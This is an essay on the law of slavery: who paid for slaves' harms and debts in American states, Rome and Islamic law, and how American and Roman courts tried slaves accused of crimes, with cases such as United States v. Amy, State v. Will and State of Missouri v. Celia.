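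The principle is sensible, but it does not lead to Napton's result. If responsibility is proportional to power, an owner with a good deal of power should pay a good deal. Ewing had far more control over Anderson than an employer had over a hired man, yet employers paid for their servants' carelessness at work. Napton could have distinguished deliberate killing, as English law did, but then the limits on an owner's power would have added little to his argument. Ruffin, who thought the owner's power had to be absolute, had reached the same result two years earlier.

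### Careless owners in Virginia

Virginia's legislators had made some owners pay much earlier. The Virginia General Assembly's *Laws of Virginia* for April 1692 made owners compensate anyone harmed by a slave living at a "quarter" (a separate settlement on a plantation) with no Christian overseer. *An act concerning Servants and Slaves* (1705) repeated the rule and treated the damage as if the owner had done it personally. Higginbotham and Kopytoff infer that an owner who provided an overseer was not liable.

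Higginbotham and Kopytoff also describe a 1705 law on dishonest millers. A miller who ground grain out of turn, ground it badly or kept too large a share owed the customer fifteen shillings. If the miller was a slave, he received thirty lashes for the first offence and forty for the second, and the customer got no money. From the third offence onward, the owner paid. By then he could hardly claim ignorance of the miller's conduct, so the rule resembled the one for vicious dogs. By contrast, an owner owed 200 pounds of tobacco the first time his slave stole a hog. They suggest this may have been because the owner's household got the meat.

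Where no such statute applied, Virginians probably followed the servant rule. In *Barrett v. Gibson* (1731), a black woman in Gibson's household burned down his tobacco store. The colony executed her, but Barrett, who had tobacco inside, could not recover its value from Gibson. The case report does not say whether she was a slave, though Higginbotham and Kopytoff think she was.

### The same loss under each rule

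Suppose again that a slave worth 900 does 1,500 of damage, and the owner neither ordered nor approved it. The table includes the cattle and dog rules for comparison, although the judges rejected them.

| Rule | Owner pays | Victim still short |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straying cattle | 1,500 | 0 |
| Vicious dog, owner knew | 1,500 | 0 |
| Vicious dog, owner did not know | 0 | 1,500 |
| Servant, careless at the owner's work | 1,500 | 0 |
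| Servant, deliberate wrong | 0 | 1,500 |
| Bay's version of *Snee*, careless field work | 0 | 1,500 |
| Missouri statute, listed crime | 900 | 600 |
| Arkansas statute, listed offence | 1,500 | 0 |
| Virginia, quarter without an overseer | 1,500 | 0 |

The Missouri owner paid what a Roman owner would have lost by surrender, but he kept the slave. Butler's and Bay's rules also differ in how much care they encourage. In the earlier example of the slave and the brazier, the expected harm was 150 and a watchman cost 120. The owner would hire the watchman under Butler's rule, because he would otherwise expect to lose 150, but not under Bay's, because he would expect to lose nothing without one.

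### White people who owned no slaves

Morris attributes the differences between states partly to the political influence of white people who owned no slaves, and who bore the risk of harm from slaves without sharing the profits. Two judges mentioned them openly. Watkins wanted wider liability in Arkansas to remove "causes of jealousy and ill-feeling" against slave owners. Green wrote that most people in Tennessee owned no slaves and urgently needed the protection. Tennesseans had held a major debate over slavery the year before, and a lawyer in *Wright* felt able to call it an evil in open court, although his client was suing over the death of a slave.

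Resentment of slave owners was also fairly strong in Missouri and Arkansas, where slaves were a smaller share of the population. Alabama and Mississippi were new states too, and their legislators readily changed the common law on married women's property. But both states had very large slave populations and kept the owners' immunity. Morris adds that Bay decided *Snee* before poorer white voters had much political influence in South Carolina.

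The explanation works best for the Arkansas and Missouri statutes. Tennessee had the same resentments, and a judge there asked for a statute, but the legislature did not pass one. Morris can only speculate that an older state was more attached to the common law. North Carolina's up-country had many white opponents of slavery, but Morris resorts to Ruffin's personal views to explain the state's law, though he suggests that Pearson's instruction to the jury may have reflected pressure from those opponents. Virginia's rule about quarters predates the democratic politics he describes by more than a century.

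Morris acknowledges that historians know too little about these white people to say exactly how they shaped the law. In *Wright*, *Leggett* and *Ewing*, the person asking for money was another slave owner, and the courts had to decide which owner should bear the loss of a dead man's price. The families of Jerry and Henry had no claim under any of the rules.

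## When did a slave's bargain bind the owner?

When the slave Hesychus lent money at Puteoli, his owner acquired the right to be repaid. If another man's slave had bought grain there on credit and never paid, the seller could not have sued anyone under the oldest Roman law, because a slave could not be a party to a lawsuit and a contract bound only the people who had made it. In Scott's translation, Ulpian writes that "a slave cannot owe anything, nor can anything be due to a slave", and adds that people who speak of a slave's debts are describing a fact, not a legal obligation. Zwalve (2002), in *Callistus' Case*, quotes Gaius's maxim that slaves can make their owners' position better but not worse.

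Not being bound by their slaves' contracts suited owners while few slaves ran businesses. According to Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, this changed when Rome's conquests brought in large numbers of slaves and the heads of families put many of them in charge of trade. Suppliers were reluctant to deal with a slave whose owner could ignore the contract, so owners began to lose business.

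The praetor responded by letting creditors sue the owner. Over time he offered six kinds of claim, and how much a creditor could recover depended on what the owner had done, known or gained.

| Ground for the claim | Most the owner had to pay |
|---|---|
| He ordered or approved the deal | The whole debt |
| He put the slave in charge of a ship | The whole debt, if it fell within the appointment |
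| He put the slave in charge of a shop or other business | The whole debt, if it fell within the appointment |
| He let the slave have a fund to manage | The value of the fund, after deducting what the slave owed him |
| He gained from the deal | The amount he gained |
| He knew the slave was trading with the fund | The trading stock, which he had to share with the other creditors |

The jurists applied this scale to a slave who ran a ship on his own account. If the owner had agreed to it, he owed all the ship's debts. If he merely knew about it, he had to share the trading stock with the creditors. If he knew nothing, he owed only up to the value of the slave's fund.

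### Orders, ships and shops

An owner who told someone to do business with his slave was liable for the whole of any resulting debt. Gaius thought this fair because the creditor was relying on the owner's credit more than on the slave's. The owner could give the order by word of mouth, by letter or through a messenger, and it could cover one loan or all the slave's dealings. Ulpian's example of a general order, in Scott's translation, is "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk." The owner could revoke the order until the slave had run up a debt. If he approved a deal afterwards, he was as liable as if he had ordered it.

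A ship's captain might be hundreds of miles from the owner when he needed a new sail. Ulpian points out, in Scott's translation, that a shop's customers can find out who the manager is, but people who deal with a ship's captain often don't have the time or opportunity. The praetor therefore let these people sue whoever took the ship's profits. It made no difference whether the captain was free or a slave, or whose slave he was.

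The owner was bound only by contracts within the scope of the captain's appointment. If he had appointed the captain to carry vegetables or hemp and the captain took on marble instead, the owner was not bound. A lender who advanced money for repairs had to show that the ship needed them and that he had not lent much more than they would cost. The jurist Africanus also raises the case of someone who lends money for a sail on an island where nobody sells sails. But the lender did not have to prove that the captain had spent the money on the ship. If the captain borrowed it honestly and then kept it, the jurist Ofilius held the owner liable, because the owner had chosen him. Lenders thus had to check what they could see when they made the loan, and the owner bore the risk that his captain would later turn dishonest.

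Only the captain could bind the owner by contract. People could not sue the owner over a deal with an ordinary sailor, but they could sue him over a wrong the sailor committed. Ulpian explains that someone who appoints a captain invites people to contract with that captain. Someone who takes on sailors gives no such invitation, but he should make sure they do not cheat or harm anyone.

The same rules covered managers of shops and other businesses, some of whom were children. An owner who did not want to answer for a manager's deals could put up a notice forbidding them. It had to be in front of the shop, in plain letters that people could read from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. A customer who said he could not read was still bound by it. The owner was liable again if rain destroyed the notice, or if the manager took it down to cheat someone, unless the customer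 took part in the fraud. An owner who kept changing the list of people forbidden to deal with his manager was liable to all of them.

Paul records a case about the limits of a slave's appointment. Titianus Primus had put a slave in charge of lending money against pledges. The slave also took on the debts of barley dealers, and then ran away. A creditor sued Primus, who replied that he had never appointed the slave for that sort of business. The prefect in charge of Rome's food supply ruled against Primus because the slave had also rented granaries and made payments to many people. On appeal, Paul and the emperor's other legal advisers thought Primus should win, but the emperor upheld the ruling. Zwalve thinks Primus lost because he had let the slave do this for a long time, so outsiders could reasonably assume the slave had authority. Paul's short report does not say that Primus knew what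 the slave was doing, though he probably knew about the granaries.

### The peculium

Many slaves traded without any order or appointment, using a *peculium*. This was a fund that the slave managed but the owner legally owned. It could contain land, goods, money, debts due from outsiders, and even other slaves, who might have funds of their own. In one problem in the *Digest*, the peculium of a slave named Stichus includes another slave, Pamphilus, who is worth ten gold pieces and owes their owner five. The jurist says a creditor of Stichus may count Pamphilus at his full value of ten, without deducting the debt, because nobody can be part of his own peculium.

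The owner created the fund, called a peculium, by handing property over or by treating property the slave already held as handed over. The owner's accounts, not the slave's, determined what was in it. He could add to the fund, reduce it or take it away. In Scott, the jurist Marcian approves a colleague's remark that a peculium resembles a man, since it is born, grows, shrinks and dies. If the owner emptied the fund to defeat creditors, however, the court counted what he had removed as still part of it.

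Under the action on the peculium, the slave's fund, a creditor could sue the owner up to the fund's value. The owner was liable even if he did not know about the deal or had forbidden it. A shop notice reading "I forbid any business to be transacted with my slave Januarius" protected him from the claim for managers' debts but not from this one. He was not liable if the slave had guaranteed a stranger's debt merely as a favour. If the slave died, or the owner sold or freed him, creditors had a year to sue the former owner.

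Before other creditors were paid, the owner could deduct from the fund whatever the slave owed him or others in his household. Ulpian justifies this by saying that the law presumes the owner had already proceeded against his slave, ahead of the other creditors. This is a fiction, because no owner could sue his own slave. After the deduction, the first creditor to win a judgment took his full debt if the fund could cover it, without sharing with the others, even if another creditor had sued earlier.

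A creditor could recover more than the peculium was worth if the owner had gained from the deal. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius, uses 5,000 to pay one of his owner's creditors, and spends the rest on something else. The owner owes Titius the first 5,000 whatever the peculium is worth, and the other 5,000 only as far as the peculium will cover it.

The jurists argued about what counted as a gain to the owner. Grain that a slave bought for the household counted even if it burned in the granary, and repairs counted even if the house then fell down. Ornamental plasterwork did not count unless the owner had agreed to it, because he should not have to pay for work he would not have done himself. The lender could remove the plaster if he could do so without damaging the house.

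In 222 a man named Callistus wrote to the emperor Alexander Severus about these limits. He had made a contract with a slave, and the owner was offering him no more than the peculium. The emperor's office answered that this was normally all an owner owed. Callistus could recover more if the owner had gained from the deal, or if the slave managed a business and had made the contract as part of it. How much a creditor could recover therefore depended heavily on whether the slave was running the owner's shop or trading with a peculium, and the two could look the same from outside.

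### Dividing a fund of 100

The sixth claim took away the owner's right to be paid first. It applied when a slave traded with all or part of his peculium and the owner knew and did not object, even if he had not approved. If the business could not pay its debts, the owner had to divide the stock and the proceeds among all the creditors, himself included, in proportion to what each was owed. He carried out the division himself, and a creditor could sue him for knowingly giving too little.

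Suppose a slave has a peculium worth 100, all of it trading stock. He owes his owner 40 and two outside creditors, A and B, 60 each, so his debts total 160. A wins a judgment first.

| | Owed | Action on the peculium | Sharing of trading stock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Owner | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| A | 60 | 60 | 37.5 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 37.5 |

In the action on the peculium, the owner deducts his 40, A takes the remaining 60 and B gets nothing. If the owner and both creditors share the stock, each receives 100/160, or 62.5 per cent, of his claim. Sharing shifts 15 from the owner to the outside creditors. A would still rather sue on the peculium if he could be sure of coming first, because he would receive 22.5 more. But a creditor with an even chance of coming first could expect only 30 from that action, less than the 37.5 he would get by sharing.

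Julian gives a similar example, in Scott's translation. The stock is worth 30 gold pieces, the owner has lent the business 15, and two other creditors have lent 30 between them. An owner who takes his whole 15 has taken too much. He should take 10 and give each of the others 10.

Sharing is less attractive when the slave has other property. Suppose the peculium also contains silver plate worth 80, which did not come from the business. The silver is outside the sharing scheme, so A and B still receive 37.5 each. In the action on the peculium, though, the fund is now worth 180. The owner deducts his 40, which leaves 140 to pay debts of 120, so both creditors recover everything. Gaius gives this as a reason creditors often did better to sue on the peculium, since a slave might trade with only a quarter of it. A creditor had to choose carefully, because he could not use both actions for the same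 debt.

Ulpian also dealt with slaves who ran more than one business. If a slave made cloaks and wove linen, the creditors of each trade shared only in the stock of that trade. Two shops in the same trade, one of them across the Tiber, also counted separately. Ulpian reasoned that each creditor "gave credit rather to the business than to the party himself".

Historians disagree about whether the praetor first made owners liable in full or only up to a limit. According to Heine and Quintavalla, most specialists think the limited claims came last, partly because Gaius and the *Digest* both put most of the unlimited ones first. The historian Luuk de Ligt argues that the limited claims came first, because praetors would at first have protected the heads of families and made them liable in full only later, when praetors paid more attention to creditors. The order of the texts is weak evidence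 for either view. Ulpian says that the praetor chose to deal first with contracts that made the owner liable for the whole amount and then with the peculium, which sounds like a choice about how to arrange the claims, not a record of when each was introduced.

### Was the peculium a company?

An owner who gave a slave 100 to trade with could lose the 100 and whatever he had gained from the business, but the creditors could not take his house. This looks like the limited liability of a modern shareholder. Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Enrico Perotti argued in a 2011 article, summarised in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020), that a slave with several owners gave them most of what a corporation offers: limited liability in practice, a manager whose contracts took effect directly, a business that could survive changes of owner or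 manager, and slight protection for its assets against the owners' other creditors.

Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, regard a business as a separate legal entity only if its own creditors have the first claim on its assets, ahead of the owner's personal creditors. They call this priority *entity shielding*, and they deny that the peculium was a legal entity because it probably had too little of it. Without entity shielding, someone lending to the business has to worry about the owner's other debts too.

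Suppose that the peculium is again worth 100 and that A and B are still owed 60 each, but that the slave owes his owner nothing. The owner is bankrupt, with no other property and personal debts of 280. If the business were a company, A and B would have the first claim on its 100 and would receive 50 each. If they rank equally with the owner's personal creditors, the 100 has to cover debts of 400, and A and B get 15 each. If the owner were richer, A and B would also be worse off than his personal creditors, who could reach the peculium while limited liability kept A and B from his other property. Hansmann and colleagues call this combination a sort of "anti-entity" and know of no modern equivalent.

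They admit that the sources are unclear. Their main evidence is the *peculium castrense*, the fund that a son in his father's power earned as a soldier. Creditors of that fund came ahead of the father's creditors. They infer that creditors of an ordinary peculium had no such priority, since otherwise the soldier's fund would not have needed a special rule. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because the soldier's fund was unusual in other ways too. The son could dispose of it and leave it by will, so it was much closer to his own property. Some Roman-law scholars have supposed that creditors of ordinary peculia also had priority.

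Hansmann and colleagues also suggest why giving business creditors priority might have been a bad idea. An owner on the edge of bankruptcy could have moved his wealth into his slaves' funds and encouraged the slaves to gamble with it. If they succeeded, he would have kept the profits, and if they failed, his personal creditors would have borne the loss. This explains why Roman lawyers might have refused to grant priority, but it doesn't show that they did.

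Ulpian's ruling on the two shops is the best evidence on the other side, since it kept the creditors of one business away from assets that the other's creditors had relied on. Hansmann and colleagues accept that the ruling separated a slave's businesses from each other. They add that limited liability kept the creditors of one slave's fund from reaching the funds of the owner's other slaves. But neither rule protected a business from its owner's personal creditors.

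Zwalve calls slaves who traded with a peculium "the Roman equivalent of modern companies", but he also says that the owner deducted his own claims first, which usually left very little for anyone else. That is a reason to doubt the comparison, because a failed company repays its shareholders last. A Roman owner could put money into the business as a loan to his slave and be repaid first, at least if he did not know that the slave was trading with the peculium.

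The critics whom Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci cite also doubt that slaves with several owners were often managers, since many were ordinary workers. Any owner could break up the business by demanding a division of the common property. Most of the surviving evidence concerns small or medium-sized firms, which Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci attribute to lenders' caution and the difficulty owners had in supervising the slave and each other. On this evidence, the peculium gave owners limited liability, but nobody has shown that it gave creditors the protection they get from a company.

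### The permitted slave in Islamic law

Muslim jurists also had to decide what a trading slave's creditors could take, and some let them take the slave himself. The jurists used the term *ma'dhun*, or "permitted", for a slave whose owner had let him trade. In the Hanafi school, his trading debts attached to his person, so if his stock did not cover them, the creditors could have him sold and share the price unless the owner paid the debts. The Maliki and Shafi'i schools did not allow this. Creditors could take what he had in the business, but had to wait until he was free to collect the rest. Hanbali jurists generally held the owner liable, reasoning that his permission had encouraged people to deal with the slave.

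Suppose the stock is worth 100, outsiders are owed 120, and the owner has no claim of his own. A Hanafi owner had to pay the missing 20 or lose the slave. Under the Maliki and Shafi'i rule, the creditors had to wait for the 20 until the slave was freed, which might never happen. A Hanbali owner generally owed the 20 himself. In Rome, the creditors could not collect it from an owner who had neither authorised the business nor gained from it.

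The Hanafi rule resembled noxal surrender in that the owner could lose the slave but nothing more. It gave lenders better security than the peculium did, since a skilled trader might be worth more than his stock. Because the enslaved man was himself the security, he could be sold to a new owner after a bad year in the market.

### Gore's hides

Virginia's courts asked whether the slave had acted for the owner, as they would have asked about a free agent. They did not use a separate fund to limit what the owner owed. From 1705, Virginia's legislators punished people who traded with slaves without the owner's consent. Higginbotham and Kopytoff infer that anyone could trade with a slave whose owner did consent, and owners regularly did business this way.

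In *Gore v. Buzzard* (1833), an owner tried to use the statute to avoid paying a tanner. For four or five years, Gore had sent raw hides to Buzzard's tannery and received the leather back, entirely through his slaves. He never wrote an order or spoke to Buzzard about the business; the slaves passed on his instructions. After Buzzard died, Gore asked for an account of what he owed. He accepted the basic charges but objected to paying interest. In court, he argued that the slaves had never been his agents because he had not authorised them as the statute required.

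The Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals rejected this argument. The statute required the owner's "leave or consent" but did not say it had to be written. Gore had also dealt with two other tanners through his slaves, and he had objected only to the interest in the account. A Roman creditor in the same position would probably have said that Gore had ordered the deals or approved them afterwards, and would also have recovered the whole debt.

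Virginia's legislators took a similar approach to illegal ferries in 1840. Under their law, any fare paid to a slave who ran one counted as paid to the owner. Higginbotham and Kopytoff suspect that owners had been trying to escape prosecution by denying that the slaves worked for them.

The slaves who carried Gore's instructions could not make a binding contract for themselves or own the leather they brought home. Higginbotham and Kopytoff argue that Virginia's judges recognised a slave's human abilities when this did not interfere with an owner's property rights. Although Gore lost his case, they think that recognising slaves as agents made slaves more valuable to owners in general. A tanner who knew that the courts would make an owner pay had less reason to turn away a slave who brought hides.

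## How could property be guilty of a crime?

Nobody could sue a slave over a burned barn or an unpaid debt, but the state could prosecute a slave for a crime. In the American South, prosecutors normally brought these cases under statutes written for slaves. In 1859, a federal prosecutor in Virginia charged a slave under a statute that did not mention slaves, and two judges had to decide whether someone's property could be guilty of a crime.

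Amy, an enslaved woman, had stolen a letter containing money from the post office at Union Furnace in Patrick County. Under an 1825 act of Congress, "any person" who stole a letter from the mail had to go to prison for two to ten years. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), her lawyer, John Howard, objected at trial that a slave was not a "person" under the act. Judge Halyburton found the point so new that he put off deciding it until Chief Justice Roger Taney joined him. In the meantime the jury convicted Amy, and Howard asked the two judges for a new trial.

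Howard, acting for Amy's owner, Samuel Hairston, did not claim that she was innocent. He was content for a Virginia court to try her, and said that she "ought to be whipped, and sent about her business". Hairston objected to losing her work for up to ten years while she was imprisoned in Washington, where people might help her escape to the North after her release.

### Howard's argument

Howard accepted that Amy was a human being with intellect, feeling and will, and said this was what made her valuable. But he denied that she was a legal person. In his view, rights and duties went together, so someone with no rights could not owe the state a duty to obey its laws. He cited *Bailey v. Poindexter*, in which Virginia's highest court had recently held that slaves had no civil capacity.

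Virginia punished slaves anyway, so Howard had to explain how it could. He argued that a state's criminal laws for slaves were really commands that masters had written into statutes, and he compared these laws to those for putting down dangerous animals. He thought a legislature could punish slaves if its laws named them and set penalties that suited their condition.

Congress had done neither. Howard said a slave had no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose in prison. By his count, about half of the several hundred offences in the act carried only a fine, and barely a quarter carried only imprisonment. Stealing a letter with nothing valuable in it could bring both a fine and imprisonment. If the fines showed that Congress had not been thinking of slaves, Amy was a "person" under the act only because the letter contained money. Howard added that the Constitution entitled the accused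 to a jury of equals, which for Amy would mean a jury of twelve slaves.

Howard also argued that Congress had no power to punish slaves. Taney himself had written in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision that black Americans could not be citizens, that the federal government could deal with slaves only to protect their owners' property. Howard added that a slave who was "punished as a person" must "still be paid for as property". If the government imprisoned Amy, he argued, it would be taking private property for public use, and the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate Hairston.

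The prosecutor, John Gregory, answered that slaves were property, but that every state also punished them as persons. He told the judges they had only to look at Amy. "There she is. She is beyond doubt a human being," he said, and added that nobody had suggested she was of unsound mind. Howard replied that this proved only what he had already admitted.

Howard was right that Amy's humanity did not settle what Congress had meant by "person", but Gregory's remark about her sound mind was a better answer than Howard allowed. A criminal court asks whether the accused understood what she was doing and chose to do it, and a person who cannot own a house can do both. Conversely, a newborn who inherits a house has property rights but cannot commit a crime. Howard also conceded that states punished slaves according to "natural justice and moral obligation". If Amy could have a moral obligation not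 to steal, she could owe duties without having civil rights.

### Taney's ruling

Taney and Halyburton refused a new trial. Taney pointed out that the Constitution uses "persons" for slaves in its clauses on the slave trade, fugitives and representation. He concluded that a court should read the word the same way in an act of Congress, unless the act's purpose or other provisions clearly limited it to free people. Howard had dismissed the constitutional clauses as euphemisms chosen by men who did not want to write "slave". He was probably right about their motives, but their use of "persons" as a euphemism still shows that the word could include slaves.

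The purpose of the act also applied to slaves. Taney thought they were as likely as free people to rob the mail and did as much damage when they did. If they were exempt, a criminal could "train and tutor" a slave to steal letters for him, and since a slave could not testify, the instigator would go unpunished too. This is a good reason to cover slaves, but covering them solves only half of the problem Taney described. Punishing the slave might deter other slaves, but the instigator would still go unpunished because the slave could not testify against him.

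Taney then described the slave's "twofold character". The law protected the owner's rights in the slave as property. "As a person, he is bound to obey the law," Taney wrote, and may be punished like anyone else for breaking it. He did not answer Howard's claim that duties depend on rights. Later in the opinion he justified punishment as society's self-defence, but that would also justify shooting a mad dog without a trial, so it does not explain why a slave should be tried.

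Taney had more trouble with the fines. He agreed that Congress could not have had slaves in mind when it imposed them. Courts usually kept a prisoner in jail until the fine was paid, so even a small fine could keep a slave there for life, and jailing a slave to make the master pay would punish an innocent man. Taney doubted that a court could do either, but he did not have to decide, because Amy's offence carried only imprisonment, which he was sure slaves feared as much as free people did.

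On compensation, Taney distinguished between using a slave and punishing one. If the army seized a slave in wartime to drive a wagon, it was using the owner's property and had to pay for it. When a court imprisoned a slave for a crime, it was dealing with a person, and the owner's loss was incidental. An owner took that risk when he bought a slave. Taney left it to Congress to decide whether the government ought to pay Hairston anyway.

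Virginia could also have prosecuted Amy for the same theft, and the Constitution would have allowed both punishments. But Taney thought it unjust to punish anyone twice for the same crime. He said that if a state court had already punished her, he would have suspended her federal sentence and told the president, who could pardon her.

The judges in *Hammond v. State* had Taney's opinion printed with their own because it supported their views. In *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)*, the Federal Judicial Center finds the reasoning consistent with *Dred Scott*, since it gave slaves legal obligations but reserved rights for slaveholders. Six years before *Amy*, the abolitionist William Goodell had complained that a slave became a person when someone wanted to punish him but was a chattel on every other occasion, a remark Higginbotham and Jacobs (1992) quote in *The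 Law Only As an Enemy*.

### Separate courts and penalties

Criminal law treated slaves as persons but did not give them the same trials or sentences as free people. *The Shape of the Shackles* (Schwarz 1988), part of a study of more than four thousand slave trials, reports that Virginia's legislators gave slaves a separate criminal code in 1705. Slaves in Virginia had no right to a jury. Higginbotham and Jacobs report that a slave could be sentenced to death for at least 68 offences that carried at most a prison sentence for white people. In 1839 a Virginia court sentenced a slave to death for getting writings printed that denied masters' right to own slaves.

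Other states had harsher penalties for slaves too. A Tennessee act of 1819, which the Tennessee Supreme Court quoted in 1851, imposed death on slaves for murder, arson, rape, burglary and robbery. In *Charles v. State* (1850), the Arkansas judges upheld a law that punished a black man with death for attempting to rape a white woman, although a white man would have gone to prison. They held that the state constitution required equality only in the method of execution, when a crime carried the death penalty for both slaves and white men.

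Some states improved slaves' trials. In *State v. Washington* (1812), the North Carolina Supreme Court held that a slave convicted in a county court of a crime punishable by death or mutilation could appeal and have a completely new trial in a higher court. Georgia moved slaves' capital trials to its superior courts in 1850. A Georgia judge remarked in *Stephen v. State* that a contest between the state and a slave was so unequal that it ought to free the mind of prejudice. Article 32 of the Code Noir of 1685 had gone further, at least on paper, by having the ordinary judges try slaves under the same procedure as free people, with an appeal to the colony's highest court.

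Most slaves accused of wrongdoing never went before a judge. Higginbotham and Jacobs point out that trials took time and money, so masters and overseers did most of the punishing on the plantation. The law supported their authority to do it.

### Could a slave fight back?

If a slave was enough of a person to commit murder, a court had to decide whether he could also use the same defences as other defendants, such as self-defence or provocation. The North Carolina Supreme Court considered this in *State v. Will* (1834), five years after Thomas Ruffin declared in *State v. Mann* that the master's power must be absolute.

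Will belonged to James Battle of Edgecombe County. He quarrelled with Battle's enslaved foreman over a hoe, broke it and went off to work elsewhere. The white overseer, Richard Baxter, took a loaded gun, told the foreman to follow with a whip and rode after him. Will came when Baxter called, but then ran, and Baxter shot him in the back from a few yards away. Baxter and several slaves chased and caught him. In the struggle Will cut Baxter with a knife, and Baxter died of a wound to the arm. At most six to eight minutes had passed since the shot.

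The trial court sentenced Will to death for murder. Battle looked into the case and decided that Will had acted in self-defence. According to NCpedia's *State v. Negro Will*, Battle hired two leading lawyers for the appeal and paid one of them $1,000, an extraordinary fee.

At common law, a killing in sudden passion was manslaughter if the victim had done something the law recognised as provocation. The attorney general argued that Baxter had not. Baxter had a master's authority, and under *Mann* the courts would not punish a master for an attack that did not kill. The attorney general reasoned that something a man had a right to do could not count as provocation. He accepted that a slave could kill to save his own life, but said the danger had passed by the time Will used the knife.

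Justice William Gaston rejected this argument because it made whether Will had killed out of passion or malice depend on how well his own wound healed afterwards. Under the attorney general's theory, the shooting would count as provocation only if Will died of it, because only then would Baxter have committed a crime by shooting him. Gaston held that the court should instead ask what had moved Will at the time. He described Will as "a human being, degraded indeed by slavery", who would feel terror and anger like anyone else after being shot and hunted down. The court unanimously reduced the conviction to manslaughter.

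Ruffin joined the opinion, and the court did not overrule *Mann*. A slave still had no right to resist a whipping, however cruel, and Gaston said that running away from one was a breach of duty. The court made an allowance for human weakness, which saved Will's life but did not clear him of the crime. Gaston spoke publicly against slavery but owned slaves, a contradiction that Jackson, a later judge of the same court, examines in a study of Gaston's opinions.

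Fifteen years later, in *State v. Cæsar*, Nash, Pearson and Ruffin had to decide whether the same allowance applied when the dead man was a white stranger. Two drunken white men had attacked Caesar and another slave, Dick, late at night. The trial judge had told the jury that this was an ordinary assault, too slight to reduce a killing from murder to manslaughter. Nash and Pearson ordered a new trial, and Ruffin dissented. Nash thought the hour and the men's drunkenness made the attack far from ordinary, since there were no other white people nearby for the slaves to turn to.

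### "Any woman"

Celia, who was about nineteen, was much less likely to be heard. Her owner, a Missouri farmer named Robert Newsom, had bought her in another county. He had been having sex with her and was the father of her second child. Most of what survives of her account is in the trial record of *State of Missouri v. Celia* (1855), as told by the men who questioned her. She had warned Newsom, and told his family, that she would hurt him if he did not stop forcing her to have sex while she was sick. He told her he was coming to her cabin on the night of 23 June 1855. She put a stick in the corner, and when he came she hit him twice on the head. Once she realised he was dead, she burned the body in her fireplace. She said she had meant only to hurt him.

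She confessed to a neighbour, William Powell, who testified that he had told her he had a rope ready for her if she did not talk. He had also promised that nobody would take her children away if she talked.

An 1845 Missouri statute made it a crime "to take any woman unlawfully against her will" and force her into sex. Celia's lawyers wanted the jury to consider whether she had been resisting such a crime. According to the encyclopedia article *State of Missouri v. Celia, a Slave*, Judge William Hall refused to tell the jury that "any woman" included enslaved women. Famous Trials, which lists the surviving court papers, notes that most of her lawyers' proposed instructions are marked as refused. The jury found her guilty of first-degree murder.

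Celia then escaped from jail, apparently with help from people who wanted her appeal heard before she was hanged. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, Newsom's son caught her near the farm, where she had probably gone to see her children. The Missouri Supreme Court reviewed the record, saw no probable cause for an appeal and, in its order of 14 December, refused to delay the execution. Higginbotham and Jacobs attribute to the court a ruling that an enslaved woman could not kill her master to resist a sexual assault, but the order does not go that far. Missouri hanged her before the end of the month. The county's bill of costs includes a doctor who attended her when she gave birth to a stillborn child.

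Four years later Taney read "any person" in a criminal statute to include Amy. If Hall had read "any woman" in the same way, Celia's jury would at least have had to consider her defence. Howard's rule, that general words in a statute do not cover slaves, would have left Celia unprotected but kept Amy out of prison. Each woman got the reading that was worse for her. They were in different courts, so no single judge was inconsistent, but a woman in Celia's position had no other legal recourse. Higginbotham and Jacobs found no reported prosecution of a white man for raping a black woman in Virginia before the Civil War.

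### Two answers in Mississippi

In *State v. Jones* (1820), a Mississippi court held that killing a slave could be murder. A jury had convicted Isaac Jones of murdering a slave, and he argued that this was not a crime. Judge Clarke replied that the law punished slaves for murder, and could do so only because they were rational beings. "Can a mere chattel commit murder, and be subjected to punishment?" he asked. Common law defined murder as the malicious killing of a reasonable creature, which meant any human being, including an infant or a lunatic. Clarke held that slaves kept every right not taken away by statute, and that no Mississippi statute had taken away their right to life. The court sentenced Jones to hang.

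Taney inferred from a slave's personhood that she had to obey the criminal law. Clarke started from the same premise and concluded that the law also protected her. The Mississippi Supreme Court still followed *Jones* in 1844.

In *George v. State* (1859), a slave named George was charged with raping an enslaved girl under ten. Justice Harris held that slaves had no rights except those a statute gave them, and that the common law did not apply to them. He rejected *Jones*, attributing it to the "unmeaning twaddle" of humane judges who thought that natural law and Christianity had softened the common law. General statutes did not apply to a slave either, "neither to protect nor to render him responsible", unless they named slaves or clearly implied them. Harris found no statute on the rape of one slave by another, so he dismissed the charge and released George.

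This was Howard's rule, and here it worked in favour of an enslaved defendant and against the girl. Harris's rule left slaves unprotected against anything the legislators had overlooked, though killing them was still unlawful because Mississippi had statutes against it by then. The legislators filled this gap in 1860 by making it punishable by death or whipping for a black man to rape a black girl under twelve, but they did not extend the law to white men.

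### Orders and households at Rome

American judges rarely had to ask whether an owner's order excused a slave's crime, and Taney did not consider the question when he worried about instigators. Roman jurists did consider it. Ulpian reported that they had disagreed, in civil claims, about whether a slave who did harm on his master's orders was himself to blame. For crimes, the answer depended on how serious the act was. Ulpian wrote that slaves were forgiven for obeying their owners, or people in an owner's place such as guardians, if the act was not an atrocious crime. Alfenus wrote that a master's order did not excuse acts such as killing, stealing or piracy, even after the slave was freed. But if a master sent his slave to hold on to disputed property and a scuffle broke out, the slave was not liable for it later.

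The distinction makes sense if a slave had good reason to fear refusing. A slave told to push a neighbour off a field could hardly judge who was legally in the right, whereas anyone could see that murder was wrong. Still, it was a lot to expect a slave to refuse an order to kill, for the reason Celsus had given in civil claims.

Romans punished slaves most harshly when the victim was their owner. In AD 61 a slave murdered his owner, Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city of Rome. Tacitus writes in his *Annals* that either Pedanius had gone back on an agreed price for the slave's freedom or the two men were rivals over a lover. Old custom required the execution of every slave living under the same roof, about four hundred people. Crowds protested because most of the slaves were plainly innocent, and some senators agreed.

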